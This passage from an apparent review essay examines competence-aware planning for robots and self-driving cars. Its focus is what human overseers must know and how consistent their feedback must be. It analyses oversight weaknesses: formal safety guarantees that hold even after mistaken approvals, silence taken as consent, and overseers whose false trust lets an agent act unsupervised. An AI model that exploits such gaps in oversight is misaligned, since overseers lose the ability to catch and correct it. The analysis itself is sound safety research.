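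### Revising T during deployment

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that, unlike a CAS, updates T while the robot is working. The robot's map consists of places and the routes between them. For each route, T contains the probability of getting through and the probability of each class of failure. A failure is catastrophic if nobody can rescue the robot, as after a collision, and non-catastrophic if a person can, as when the robot stops in front of an obstacle that isn't there.

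"Introspective perception" means predicting where the robot's own perception will go wrong. Rabiee and colleagues trained a neural network to pick out the parts of a camera image where the robot was likely to misjudge depth, using a separate depth camera to provide the correct depths. They then trained a second model to predict from those parts whether the robot was about to fail, using records in which a human operator had marked failures. The second model contains two networks, and the planner uses a warning only if both support it. Each prediction and each actual failure updates the failure probabilities for that route by Bayes' rule. The robot can therefore learn to avoid a corridor with reflective surfaces before crashing there.

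The comparison planner counts past failures on each route, so it has to fail somewhere before it can learn to avoid that place. Both systems ran in environments not used in training.

| Test | Tasks | Tasks completed, introspective planner | Tasks completed, failure-counting planner | Catastrophic failures avoided (introspective / counting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 93% / 60% |
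| Real robot, indoor maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 100% / 60% |
| Real robot, floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% | 100% / 55% |

These are good results, but the real-world ones come from only 31 tasks. In a separate test of its predictions, the system correctly predicted each type of failure a little over 70% of the time. Most of the errors came from hazards that looked very different from those in the training data. The system also warns only about failures that start with a perception error. It would not warn about a pull door that the camera captures clearly, so the problem would show up only after the robot failed to open the door.

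Splitting the problem into two stages did help with unfamiliar places. Rabiee and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to predict failures directly from whole camera images. This classifier did about as well as their system in the environment where both were trained, but much worse in a new one. Anyone checking a domain model therefore has reason to test a failure detector outside the places where its developers collected their data.

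A planner can also leave T unchanged and avoid places where T may be wrong. In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024), the vehicle estimates which regions of its camera image its perception model handles poorly. One version of the planner discards paths that lead close to those regions and chooses the best of the rest. If no safe path remains, the vehicle backs up a little and turns away. This reduces the area in which the domain model has to be correct, without help from an overseer. But the vehicle needs a correct estimate of where its perception is unreliable, and the errors that Rabiee and colleagues found suggest that such estimates are weakest for unfamiliar hazards.

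## What must the overseer know about the agent?

The overseer has to catch whatever the designers got wrong in the domain model. Suppose a self-driving car cannot safely turn left at a junction when a parked van blocks its view of the crossing. To prevent such a turn, the driver has to know about this weakness, notice that a van is blocking the view, and take the wheel in time. The overseer assumption covers only whether the overseer understands the agent's capabilities, but even a driver who understands them perfectly will not prevent the turn while reading a message.

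### Knowing, noticing and acting

An overseer can know what an agent can do without knowing how it works. In the earlier example of a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors, an overseer who approves the first kind and refuses the second knows enough about doors, even without knowing why the robot fails. But the overseer must be able to recognize the situations the agent can't handle. For example, a driver at a junction can use the fact that the car can't see past a van, but not the average accuracy of its pedestrian detector.

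The boundary must also account for what the agent will do next. Edging out from behind a truck is reasonable if the car will then wait for a gap, but dangerous if it will go regardless. An overseer who approves Edge is therefore assuming that the car will wait.

If safety is the only goal, the overseer can underestimate the robot's abilities but not overestimate them. Someone who believes that the robot can't open any door will refuse every infeasible attempt to open one, along with many that would have worked. The overseer spends extra effort on these unnecessary refusals.

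The overseer must also be able to notice a problem and act on it in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a general framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong until there is enough evidence to step in. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to detect them and interpret them correctly. Interpretation depends partly on what the overseer already believes, so knowledge of the agent matters here too. Two drivers may both see the van, but only the one who knows about the weakness will read it as a warning. The cues also have to come early enough. If the first visible sign of trouble appears two seconds before a crash, a driver who needs three seconds to take over cannot use it.

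Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer is able to intervene and whether intervening is feasible at that moment. Ability includes authority, skill, willingness, a correct grasp of the situation, and coordination with anyone else who shares the job. Feasibility depends on how often the overseer has to step in, how much effort and money that takes, and what harm the intervention could do. When they tried the framework on an AI system for hiring, they wrote down the roles and found that two appointed overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. Basich and colleagues give an example constraint related to ability, which forbids the car from handing control to a drowsy driver.

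In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. They also distinguish three improvements that people tend to group together as "autonomy": better choice of actions, a wider range of possible actions, and better means to authorise, check, contain and undo what the agent does. An update that gives an agent new tools therefore adds to what its overseer must know, and the overseer may not learn about the tools until the agent uses them.

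### What level-safety guarantees

The CAS papers turn the overseer's judgement into a formal guarantee called level-safety. A system is level-safe if

κ(s, a) ⊆ κ_H(s, a) for every state s and action a.

The overseer would allow every level that the agent may use. For the left turn, κ might contain the levels "no autonomy" and "supervised autonomy", while κ_H contains both of these and "verified autonomy". This car is level-safe, but it would not be if κ contained "unsupervised autonomy" and κ_H did not.

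An agent that never changed κ would stay level-safe but never gain autonomy. Gated exploration lets κ grow. For a given state and action, the agent draws a level at random from those it may already use and their immediate neighbours. In the experiments of Basich and colleagues, the agent was initially more likely to draw levels with a lower expected cost, and a level's probability rose the longer the agent went without drawing it. If the agent already has permission to use the level it draws, κ stays the same. Otherwise, it asks the overseer and adds the level to κ only if the overseer approves.

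Proposition 2 in the journal paper states that an agent which starts level-safe and follows this procedure stays level-safe. The proof is short:

1. At the start, κ lies inside κ_H by assumption.
2. Suppose that κ later contains a new level for some state and action. Gated exploration adds a level only after the overseer says yes.
3. By definition, κ_H contains every level that the overseer would allow with nonzero probability. The overseer has just allowed this one, so it belongs to κ_H.
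4. The same argument covers every new level, so κ never leaves κ_H.

The third step is the key to the proof, and it shows how weak the result is. No permission can violate level-safety, because granting it proves that the level was in κ_H. This holds even when the overseer grants permission by mistake, under pressure, or after tapping the wrong part of a touchscreen.

A passenger wants a different guarantee, κ ⊆ F, where F(s, a) is the set of levels at which the agent can attempt action a in state s without unacceptable risk. Proposition 2 establishes κ ⊆ κ_H, so the guarantee follows if κ_H ⊆ F, meaning that the overseer never allows what the agent can't safely do. This condition is the overseer assumption. If the overseer would let the car turn left past the van unsupervised, the car can make the turn and crash while remaining level-safe throughout.

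The proposition also depends on the initial κ. Designers choose it, so they have to know in advance what the overseer would allow. Basich and colleagues recommend a tighter profile where failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians or in poor visibility, and a looser one on motorways if tests show a low risk. They also assume a single overseer whose κ_H never changes. If one driver grants a permission and another drives the car the next day, the proof does not cover the second driver. It also does not cover a driver who later changes their mind, because gated exploration has no step that removes a level from κ.

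### When the overseer is wrong about the agent

Basich and colleagues remark that a CAS is only as competent as its overseer believes, and give the example of an overseer whose poor understanding lowers the system's competence. The settings of their navigation experiment, in which a simulated car drives around Amherst, Massachusetts, also show what happens in the opposite case.

In that experiment, driving costs 10, supervising costs 1 and an override costs 10, the same as when the car is behind the parked truck. Answering a request for approval costs 2, and each refusal adds a penalty of 3. At junctions, the car starts with permission to use every level except unsupervised autonomy. The table gives the cost of one left turn at each level, excluding the cost of the turn itself and weighting all other costs equally.

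| Level | Overseer never objects | Overseer always objects |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 10 | 10 |
| Verified | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 for the refusal, then 10 for driving |
| Supervised | 1 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Unsupervised | 0, once permitted | Not permitted |

Suppose first that the car turns left perfectly well but its driver doubts it and takes the wheel every time. Supervision then costs 11 and manual driving 10, so the car learns to hand over control. The mistake is then hard to undo, because the car receives no feedback while the driver drives, and the driver no longer sees the car attempt a left turn. The driver's doubt could also lead a capable car to take detours. By the hundredth trip in the experiment, the car had changed its routes to avoid places where it expected to need a lot of help, such as the town centre.

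If the driver has milder doubts and overrides only half the turns, the cost of supervision is 1 + 5 = 6. The car still turns left under supervision but never gets permission to do it alone.

Suppose the car cannot safely make the turn past a parked van, but its driver thinks it can. The driver watches and never overrides, so supervision costs 1 and the share of overrides is zero. In this experiment, the simulation granted consent to unsupervised autonomy when the likelihood of an override was below 0.15, a looser limit than the 0.05 used for the car behind the parked truck. The car therefore gets permission to act alone, and does so because acting alone costs 0. Nothing in its model prevents this, because the model treats every turn as certain to succeed.

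This mistake is even harder to undo than the driver's doubt. Basich and colleagues set the probability of an override under unsupervised autonomy to zero in this domain, so no later signal can return the car to supervision. Even a collision would not do so, because a CAS never revises T. A real driver would presumably intervene after the first crash, but the assumption is meant to prevent that crash.

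Overrating the agent does more harm when the overseer is consistent. The simulated overseers' slips are random signals, and under supervision half of those are overrides. A driver who wrongly believes that the turn is safe and is 80% consistent will override 10% of the time by accident. This is below the 15% threshold, so the car is allowed to make the turn unsupervised. If the same driver is only 60% consistent, accidental overrides make up 20% of the signals, and the car stays under supervision. The dividing line is 70% consistency. Training this driver to apply their rule more reliably, without correcting the rule, would remove the car's only protection.

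### Blocking is harder than teaching

An overseer uses signals to stop the agent's current action and to teach the agent what to expect next time. An overseer can teach the agent well and still be bad at stopping its actions.

If an overseer gives the right signal 90% of the time, there is a 99.8% chance that most of the signals will be right after ten attempts at the same infeasible action. An agent that follows the majority will therefore almost certainly learn that the action is infeasible. Agents can also learn from much less reliable feedback. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) tested simulated teachers who labelled each action right or wrong and sometimes gave the wrong label. The learner still converged completely as long as the error rate stayed below one half, where the labels carry no information. In the navigation experiment of Basich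 and colleagues, a car with a 90% consistent overseer reduced its costs on a fixed route after fewer than 40 signals.

But the same overseer lets through one infeasible attempt in ten. Over ten infeasible attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If that attempt causes a collision, neither a correct signal on the next attempt nor a majority vote over repeated signals can undo it.

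To have a 99% chance of stopping all of 100 infeasible attempts, an overseer needs a slip rate q with (1 − q)¹⁰⁰ = 0.99, which is about 0.0001, or one slip in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that an overseer is that reliable would take roughly 30,000 attempts without a slip, so nobody is likely to check it directly.

The overseer can be somewhat less reliable if the agent learns from being stopped. If the agent gives up an action after ten attempts, the overseer has to stop only those ten, and a slip rate of one in 1,000 is enough for the same 99%. The ten attempts are for each situation, however, so an agent that has to learn about ten kinds of junction, without generalising from one to the next, makes 100 attempts again.

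Verified autonomy helps in another way, because the car still carries out an approved manoeuvre under supervision. An overseer who wrongly approves one request in ten and then misses one override in ten lets through only one attempt in 100, if the two errors are independent. The second check does not help when both errors come from the same false belief. A driver who wrongly thinks the car can see past the van will approve the turn and then see no reason to override it.

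The overseer could also try to be more careful, but caution alone leads to many needless overrides. A hypothetical driver catches 90% of the turns the car can't make and needlessly overrides 10% of those it can. In the textbook model of signal detection, the evidence for each kind of turn follows a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width but different centres. Under this model, to miss only one in 10,000 of the turns the car can't make, the driver would have to override about 88% of those it can. Supervising the turns the car can make would then cost 9.8 each, almost as much as driving. To block reliably without overriding the agent so often, the driver has to get better at telling the two kinds of turn apart, either by knowing the agent better or by getting clearer cues.

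### How beliefs about the agent change the feedback

An overseer's false beliefs about how the agent will behave after an action distort feedback, as do false beliefs about the action itself. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of behaviours and training pushes the agent towards the ones they prefer. In the paper's example, a person compares a short route along the edge of a cliff with a long route far from it. The short route is better for a flawless driver, so a person who assumes the agent will drive flawlessly prefers it. If the trained agent turns out to be clumsy, following that preference sends it over the cliff.

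Dandekar and colleagues also bound the loss that a person's mistaken belief about the agent can cause. They call a belief ideal if it leads to the best agent that training could produce from those comparisons. Let δ be the gap, for one state and action, between the value the person expects and the value under an ideal belief. The resulting agent then loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected reward, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.98, this limit is 50 times δ. The proof assumes noise-free preferences and an agent that obeys every one of them.

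One test of this idea used a small simulated grid with cliffs. For an agent that moved at random half the time, the average return was −7.36 when the simulated judge knew this and −8.45 when the judge assumed perfect control. Agents trained on such overconfident judgements learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off. Underrating the agent lowered returns more here. A flawless agent earned 7.92 with a judge who knew its ability, but only 3.47 with one who expected random moves half the time. Accurate beliefs did not always give the best result, as the agent with 10% random moves did best with a judge who assumed it was perfect. Which error does more harm evidently depends on the penalty for a fall and the return lost by taking a detour, so overrating an agent is most worrying where failures are severe.

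Such beliefs also influence real people's preferences. In the same paper, 138 participants compared videos of quicker and more careful driving by a simulated car. All of them judged the same kind of legal driving, but those who had first watched the car crash leaned more towards careful driving than those who had watched it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no introductory video, and the analysis kept only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

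The same problem arises when people state a goal directly. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) points out that people choose a robot's reward based on what they think the robot can do. A reward that would work for the robot they imagine may produce different behaviour in the real one, so there may be no single "true" reward for both. In the simulations of *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), simulated people underestimated the chance that a move would go astray. The error in the inferred reward stayed small when this false belief barely changed their behaviour, and grew as their behaviour departed from what the learner expected. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) showed in simulation that an agent can sometimes correct for such a belief by modelling it explicitly.

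A CAS avoids part of this difficulty because it predicts what the overseer will do without inferring what the overseer wants. If a nervous driver always overrides left turns, the prediction that the driver will override is correct whatever the reason. But the planner uses that prediction to choose a level of autonomy, which makes sense only if the driver's responses reflect what the driver would choose.

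### When silence is not consent

The agent can also be wrong about the overseer's options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper saw the cheaper packet too will conclude that they like flashy wrapping and high prices. The robot is wrong about the shopper's "choice set", the options they could actually have chosen.

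The mistake matters because robots of this kind interpret a choice by comparing it with its alternatives. The usual formula gives the probability that a person whose preferences are θ makes choice c from the set C:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β · r_θ(c′)).

Here r_θ(c) is the reward of the choice, β measures how reliably the person picks the best option, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If the robot sums over the wrong options, it infers different preferences from the same choice.

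Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who shows a robot the best path available to them across a grid with lava. The researchers measured regret, the reward that the robot loses because it is wrong about which paths the person could choose from (the choice set).

| The robot's assumed set | Is the best option really open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
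| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

Many errors were harmless, and the median regret was zero in every row. The last row was far worse than the others, with regret reaching 24.7 in one case. In that row, the person may pick the least bad of several poor paths, while every alternative the robot considers is better. The person's choice then looks like the worst option, and the robot concludes that the person likes lava when they actually dislike it.

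An overseer's silence can mislead a CAS in the same way. When the driver doesn't override, the car records "none" and treats it as a choice not to override. If the driver was looking away or had no time to reach the wheel, overriding was not an option. The car's assumed set of options is then too large, and the real set lacks the best one, which is to override. In the simulations, this kind of error was fairly mild because a person with at least two options still rejects something worse than what they choose, but a driver who cannot intervene has only one option and rejects nothing. The car still counts the silence as approval of a manoeuvre that the driver would have stopped.

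Researchers disagree about whether a robot should overestimate or underestimate the options a person has. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, since this makes the disastrous partial overlap less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a small one. In their example, a person with limited control of a robot arm tries to show it how to carry coffee upright but cannot avoid spilling at least three quarters of the cup. A robot that assumes the person could have spilled none infers that they wanted to spill it. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates a person's options becomes certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them learns nothing.

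For an overseer's silence, the second recommendation fits better. A car that wrongly treats its driver as unable to intervene ignores a useful signal and stays under supervision longer than necessary, while one that makes the opposite mistake counts the silence towards permission to act alone. As published, the CAS model does not record whether the driver could have intervened, so it gives the same weight to silence from a driver with both hands near the wheel and a driver who is asleep.

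## What counts as consistent feedback?

A driver who sleeps through every journey gives the car the same signal every time, but the car learns nothing from it. A useful definition of consistency therefore has to involve comparing the overseer's signals with something other than each other, and Basich and colleagues compare them with a rule.

### Perfect consistency and ε-consistency

In the journal paper, Basich and colleagues assume that each situation and action has one correct signal, f(s, a). The function f depends on the features the overseer pays attention to, such as visibility or the kind of door, and on the level of autonomy. An overseer is perfectly consistent if

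λ_H(f(s, a) | s, a) = 1 for every s and a,

which means that they always give the correct signal. An overseer is ε-consistent if this probability is at least ε everywhere, for some ε between 0 and 1. Someone who is 0.9-consistent therefore gives the correct signal at least nine times in ten. The condition applies to each situation separately, so an overseer who is right 99% of the time by day and 70% of the time at dusk is only 0.7-consistent.

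The paper's "ground truth", f, is only the overseer's own rule, so the driver who wrongly trusts the car to turn left past a parked van can still be perfectly consistent.

The CAS papers define ε in three different ways. In the conference version, Basich and colleagues used it for the probability that an overseer answers two identical queries differently, "given no new information". In their 2020 paper on missing features, they used it for the noise, so that the overseer repeats a signal with probability at least 1 − ε. The current meaning dates from 2021, when *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, defined ε as the probability of the correct signal. With two possible signals, an overseer who is right 90% of the time has an ε of 0.9 in the journal paper, 0.1 in the paper on missing features and 0.18 in the conference version. The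 last figure is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, because two answers differ when exactly one is wrong. An overseer who is wrong 90% of the time also has an ε of 0.18 in the conference version.

### Four explanations for a mixed record

Suppose a robot has asked forty times whether it may open a closed door, and its overseer has approved twenty times and refused twenty times. At least four different things could have produced this split, which people might call inconsistent feedback.

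| What happened | What a closer look at the record would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips: the overseer guesses or presses the wrong button | No pattern | More signals, so that errors average out |
| Change over time: the overseer came to trust the robot | Refusals early, approvals late | Giving old signals less weight |
| Disagreement: two overseers with different rules share the job | Each person always answers the same way | A separate record for each person |
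| Hidden reasons: the overseer looks at something the robot's model leaves out | One answer for one kind of door, the other answer for the other kind | Adding the missing feature |

The number ε measures only random slips. The assumption of stationary feedback rules out change over time, and the journal paper rules out disagreement by assuming a single overseer. Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein's *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* says that earlier CAS work defined competence relative to "a single static operator", and extends the model of the operator.

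Under these assumptions, the overseer can still have reasons that are hidden from the agent. The function f takes the overseer's features as input, but the agent records each signal using its own description of the situation, which is often coarser. Feedback that is perfectly consistent given the overseer's features can therefore look erratic in the agent's records.

Some random slips come from the design of the signals. Under verified autonomy, an overseer who doesn't know whether the robot can manage a door still has to approve or refuse, and the robot records the guess as a judgement. Basich and colleagues have considered adding signals for a lack of knowledge or confidence, which would prompt the system to gather more information before acting.

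### A careful overseer who looks random

The earlier example of the robot that can't open pull doors shows how hidden reasons work. Its model records only that a door is closed, while the overseer approves push doors and refuses pull doors. Suppose the building has equal numbers of each, and the overseer gives the correct signal 90% of the time. The robot then sees approval with probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

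The first term comes from push doors and the second from pull doors that the overseer approves by mistake. With equal numbers of push and pull doors, the sum is 0.5 whether the overseer is right 60% of the time or always.

Once the robot's model includes door type, it can predict approval at push doors and refusal at pull doors, and it will be right 90% of the time in both cases. The other 10% are real slips by the overseer, which no feature can explain. If the overseer had been tossing a coin, adding door type would have left the probability of approval at 0.5 for both types. The robot can therefore tell a hidden reason from noise by adding a feature and checking whether its predictions improve.

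Better predictions let the robot choose which doors to use. If supervision costs 1 and an override costs 10, as in the navigation experiment, and the overseer overrides by the same rule, a supervised attempt at a door of unknown type has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. The expected cost is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 at a push door and 10 at a pull door. A robot that can distinguish the two types can plan a route through push doors, even if it is slightly longer.

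Adding door type changes λ and τ_H but not T, as in the earlier example of the heavy doors. Basich and colleagues argue that the system doesn't need to know the outcome of an action it isn't competent to perform, because it won't perform it. But an overseer who is right 90% of the time will mistakenly approve one in ten requests to open a pull door, so the robot will attempt some of them.

### How the agent looks for the missing feature

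The agent usually tracks far more than it uses in planning, because each feature added to the planner multiplies the number of states. In the journal paper's navigation experiment, the car tracked six features that its planner did not use. Five had two possible values and one, the weather, had three, so using all six would have multiplied the number of states by 2⁵ × 3 = 96.

Basich and colleagues therefore add features only where the feedback indicates they are needed, a method they call iterative state space refinement.

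1. **Flag uncertain states.** The algorithm flags a state if, for at least one action, no signal has a predicted probability above 1 − δ. The designer chooses δ, which must lie between 1 − ε and 1 − 1/|Σ|, where |Σ| is the number of signals. For two signals and a 0.9-consistent overseer, this puts the threshold 1 − δ between 0.5, which a coin would reach, and 0.9, which only real slips would prevent the agent from exceeding. With a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm flags the closed door.
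2. **Rule out chance.** Two signals that disagree prove very little. The algorithm supposes in turn that each signal is the correct one and asks how probable the actual record would then be. It keeps the flag only if the record is improbable in every case. If approval were correct and the overseer were right 90% of the time, ten or more refusals in twenty would occur about seven times in a million.
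3. **Search the unused features.** The algorithm picks one flagged state at random, sets part of the feedback aside for validation, and uses the rest to find promising candidates. The journal paper uses a standard method called mRMR, which favours features that are informative about the feedback without repeating each other. A candidate can be a set of features, because some are informative only in combination.
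4. **Compare the candidates.** For each candidate, the algorithm trains a new feedback profile and scores its predictions on the data it set aside. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. Unlike plain accuracy, it gives no credit for always predicting the commonest signal.
5. **Validate the winner.** In the journal experiments, the best candidate had to score above 0 and beat the current profile by at least 0.2.
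6. **Add the feature.** The agent splits its states by the new feature and recalculates λ and τ_H from the feedback it already has. The overseer does no extra work.

(In the journal paper, the prose and the pseudocode give the condition in step 2 in opposite directions. Only the pseudocode's version makes sense.)

The flagging rule can miss a reason that seldom applies. Suppose 95% of the doors are push doors. The robot then receives approval with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so the algorithm flags nothing. The overseer seems to be making slightly more mistakes than expected, and the robot keeps trying pull doors. A threshold just under 0.9 would catch this case, but it would require many more signals and an accurate value of ε. The validation step has a similar weakness. In 2021, Basich and colleagues required a score above 0.5 and an improvement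 of only 0.05, and warned that stricter requirements might exclude features that matter in a very small part of the state space, perhaps a single state.

The algorithm also treats any mixed record as a sign of a missing feature, even if the cause is that overseers disagree or that one overseer changes over time. Suppose two drivers share a car, and only the one who drives at night overrides it at junctions. If the car keeps one record for both, darkness will predict the overrides very well, and the algorithm will add it as a feature. When the drivers swap shifts, the car's predictions will be wrong at every junction. Similarly, if a driver distrusted the car in a snowy January but trusted it by May, the algorithm could mistakenly add snow as a feature.

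### When every reason is available

Proposition 4 in the journal paper says that this procedure eventually succeeds. It has four conditions:

- The agent has access to every feature that the overseer uses, or F_H ⊆ F in symbols. These features need not be in the planner yet.
- The overseer is ε-consistent.
- δ is greater than zero.
- The agent keeps receiving signals for every state and action.

Then, from some point on, no state will meet the condition for a flag. The proof has two cases. If the planner uses all the overseer's features, the agent's estimates converge on the true probabilities, and in every state one signal has a probability of at least ε, which is above the threshold. If some state remains uncertain, at least one of the overseer's features must be missing from the planner, and adding it would help. The number of features is finite, so the planner cannot keep adding missing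 ones forever.

The proof assumes that the search finds the helpful feature and that the feature passes validation. The experiments' rules don't guarantee this, because a feature that matters for one door in one building may never improve the overall score by 0.2.

The paper also remarks that adding a feature never turns a predictable state into an unpredictable one, because a state the feature affects "by definition no longer exists" once finer states have replaced it. But the finer states can be unpredictable. Suppose 90% of closed doors are light and the overseer approves them 95% of the time. The rest are heavy, and the overseer approves half of them for reasons the robot can't yet see. Overall approval is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, so the algorithm flags nothing. If it later adds door size because of some other state, the heavy doors become a separate state with an approval rate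 of 0.5, and it flags them. This usefully exposes a problem that the average had hidden, but the number of flagged states can rise before it falls. In the 2020 paper, Basich and colleagues had instead made it part of the definition of an acceptable feature that adding it must not make a predictable state unpredictable.

The condition that the agent can observe all the overseer's reasons is the hardest to meet. A car can detect the queue behind it, but probably not that its driver is late for work or has just had an argument. The 2020 paper says that the agent may have access to only some of the overseer's features, or none of them, and suggests using correlated features as stand-ins. These stand-ins fail where the correlation doesn't hold. If all the heavy doors in one building happen to be red, colour predicts refusals perfectly there but may predict nothing in the next building.

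### Overrides by two safety drivers

The journal paper's only feedback from real people comes from two safety drivers in a prototype self-driving car. Basich and colleagues counted any braking or accelerating by the driver during supervised autonomy as an override. For each driver, they calculated how strongly three override signals correlated with each of the eleven features in the car's model. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

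They concluded that no single feedback model fits everyone, because the drivers' correlations differed. They also concluded that even experts would find it hard to list in advance all the features that people use, because no correlation exceeded ±0.4.

The paper's table contradicts the figure of ±0.4. The first driver's strongest correlation is −0.399, but the second driver's include −0.410 and −0.549. These are still modest, since a correlation of −0.549 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in a signal.

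Weak correlations are also poor evidence that features are missing. In the navigation experiment, the simulated overseer overrides a right turn only if the view is blocked, a pedestrian is present and there is at least one other vehicle. If each condition is true half the time, independently of the others, each has a correlation of only 0.38 with the overrides. Yet all three features are in the car's model, and together they predict the overrides perfectly. The real drivers may have been following similar rules.

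The evidence that the drivers differed is better, though not conclusive. They agree closely on one feature, whose correlations with the three signals are −0.379, 0.257 and 0.205 for the first driver and −0.372, 0.311 and 0.208 for the second. They differ more on another, where the correlations are 0.175, −0.059 and −0.168 for the first driver and 0.325, 0.295 and −0.549 for the second. The paper identifies the features only as f₁ to f₁₁. It also does not report the number of overrides, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

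### Simulated overseers who slip

Basich and colleagues tested how much noise a CAS can tolerate by running the navigation experiment with four simulated overseers and a random route in each episode. Three had fixed consistency settings of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The fourth, described earlier, started at 0.6 and improved by 0.1 per episode. In all four cases, the car came to use the right level of autonomy in every state it could still reach. It needed roughly twice as many signals with the 0.8 overseer as with the others.

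The overseer in this experiment is right more often than the consistency setting indicates. At a setting of 0.8, the software picks a signal at random 20% of the time. It always picks from two signals (approval and disapproval, or override and no override), so half of its random picks are correct. The overseer is therefore right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the time and counts as 0.9-consistent under the paper's definition. At a setting of 0.9, the overseer is right 95% of the time, and the overseer who starts at 0.6 is right 80% of the time on the first route.

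No simulated overseer with a fixed setting was thus wrong more than one time in ten. How the system would cope with a worse one is a matter for calculation. If an overseer gives the correct one of two signals with probability p, the number of signals needed to tell which one is correct grows roughly in proportion to

p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

Going from 95% to 90% correct multiplies this by 2.4, which fits the doubling in the experiment. Going from 90% to 70% multiplies it by another nine. These simulations could not determine whether real overseers are nearer to 90% or 70%.

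The task was also simpler than choosing among four levels of autonomy. According to the paper's appendix, if the car predicted the overseer perfectly, the best level in these experiments was always either no autonomy or unsupervised autonomy, so the car only had to sort situations into two groups. In a domain where supervision is often the best choice, the car would have to estimate the probability of an override more precisely, and noise would probably matter more.

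### Delivery robots with missing features

The first tests of refinement used the simulated campus robot. In the 2020 paper, Basich and colleagues gave it a planner that knew only how busy each crosswalk was and whether each door was open or closed. The simulated overseer also considered visibility at the crosswalk and the size and type of the door. To make the search harder, the experimenters included misleading features. In one building, a door's colour always matched its size.

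With random deliveries, the robot with refinement reached the right level in nearly all states. When it repeated a single delivery, it found no missing feature for crosswalks, because it used only one crosswalk, whose visibility never changed. No algorithm can discover that visibility matters from feedback at a single level of visibility. Refinement still helped on this delivery. Without it, the robot used the right level in less than 40% of the states it had visited, over 40 percentage points worse than with refinement, even though it had received over 100 more signals.

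In 2021, Basich and colleagues repeated the random deliveries for 200 episodes with an overseer who also considered how many pedestrians were about, which the robot could not measure. The robot added the time of day as a stand-in, along with the three features it could observe directly. Proposition 4 does not cover this case because its condition did not hold. The robot then used the right level of autonomy in roughly all states, and in over 90% of the states it visited. Without refinement, the share across all states stayed at its starting value of about 93%. It was this high only because most states contain no obstacle, so the robot could handle them alone from the beginning.

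Both papers report a δ of 0.95, but the experiments cannot have used that value. It would mean flagging a state only if no signal had a probability above 0.05. With at most four signals, one always has a probability of at least 0.25, so no state would be flagged. The intended threshold was presumably 0.95.

The 2021 paper also describes a test on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a layout with push and pull doors. The robot had to get from one corner to another, and the paper shows three successive paths:

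1. Knowing nothing about kinds of door, it took the shortest path and had to ask a person to open a pull door.
2. After adding door type, it avoided that door and went through a push door instead. But then it tried another pull door, because it could not yet tell whether the overseer objected to pull doors in general or only to the first one. The overseer refused, and the robot asked for help.
3. It took a longer path that used only push doors.

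The second path shows that the robot needs both the right feature and signals from several doors before it can generalise. The test shows that the method can run on a physical robot, but it covers only one layout and one simple rule for the overseer, and the paper gives no success rates or repeated trials for it.

### Cars with cautious, conscientious and rushed drivers

In the journal paper's tests of refinement, the simulated drivers intervened for different reasons. The "Cautious" driver from the earlier snow example takes over in bad weather. The "Conscientious" driver worries about holding up the vehicle behind. The "Rushed" driver, who appears only in the obstacle-passing test, takes over when the car waits too long or fails to go when it has priority. At first, the planner used none of the additional features that these reactions depended on.

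With refinement, the car reached the right level in every state it visited in the navigation test and added only features that the drivers used. In the obstacle-passing test, it reached the right level in all or nearly all the states it visited and needed fewer than 50 signals.

In the obstacle-passing test, Basich and colleagues found that without refinement, the car stopped receiving feedback in some runs while still using the wrong level of autonomy in some episodes. This can happen if the Conscientious driver overrides Stop whenever another vehicle is waiting behind, but the car's planner ignores that vehicle. The car is then overridden on some trips but not others, and the planner may rate handing over control as better on average. If so, the car hands over on every trip, including those with nobody behind, and gets no further feedback that could correct it.

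Of the simulated drivers in these experiments, the Cautious driver, who takes over in snow that has no effect on the car, comes closest to an overseer with a fixed false belief. Refinement adds the weather to the planner, so the car learns to hand over control in snow even though there is no technical reason to. This counts as success in the experiment because the car now predicts its driver correctly. None of the simulated drivers makes the opposite mistake of trusting the car in conditions it can't handle. Refinement wouldn't help with such a driver, because the driver never overrides, the car predicts this perfectly, and the algorithm finds no state to flag.

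## Do people know what an agent can do, and does trust calibration help?

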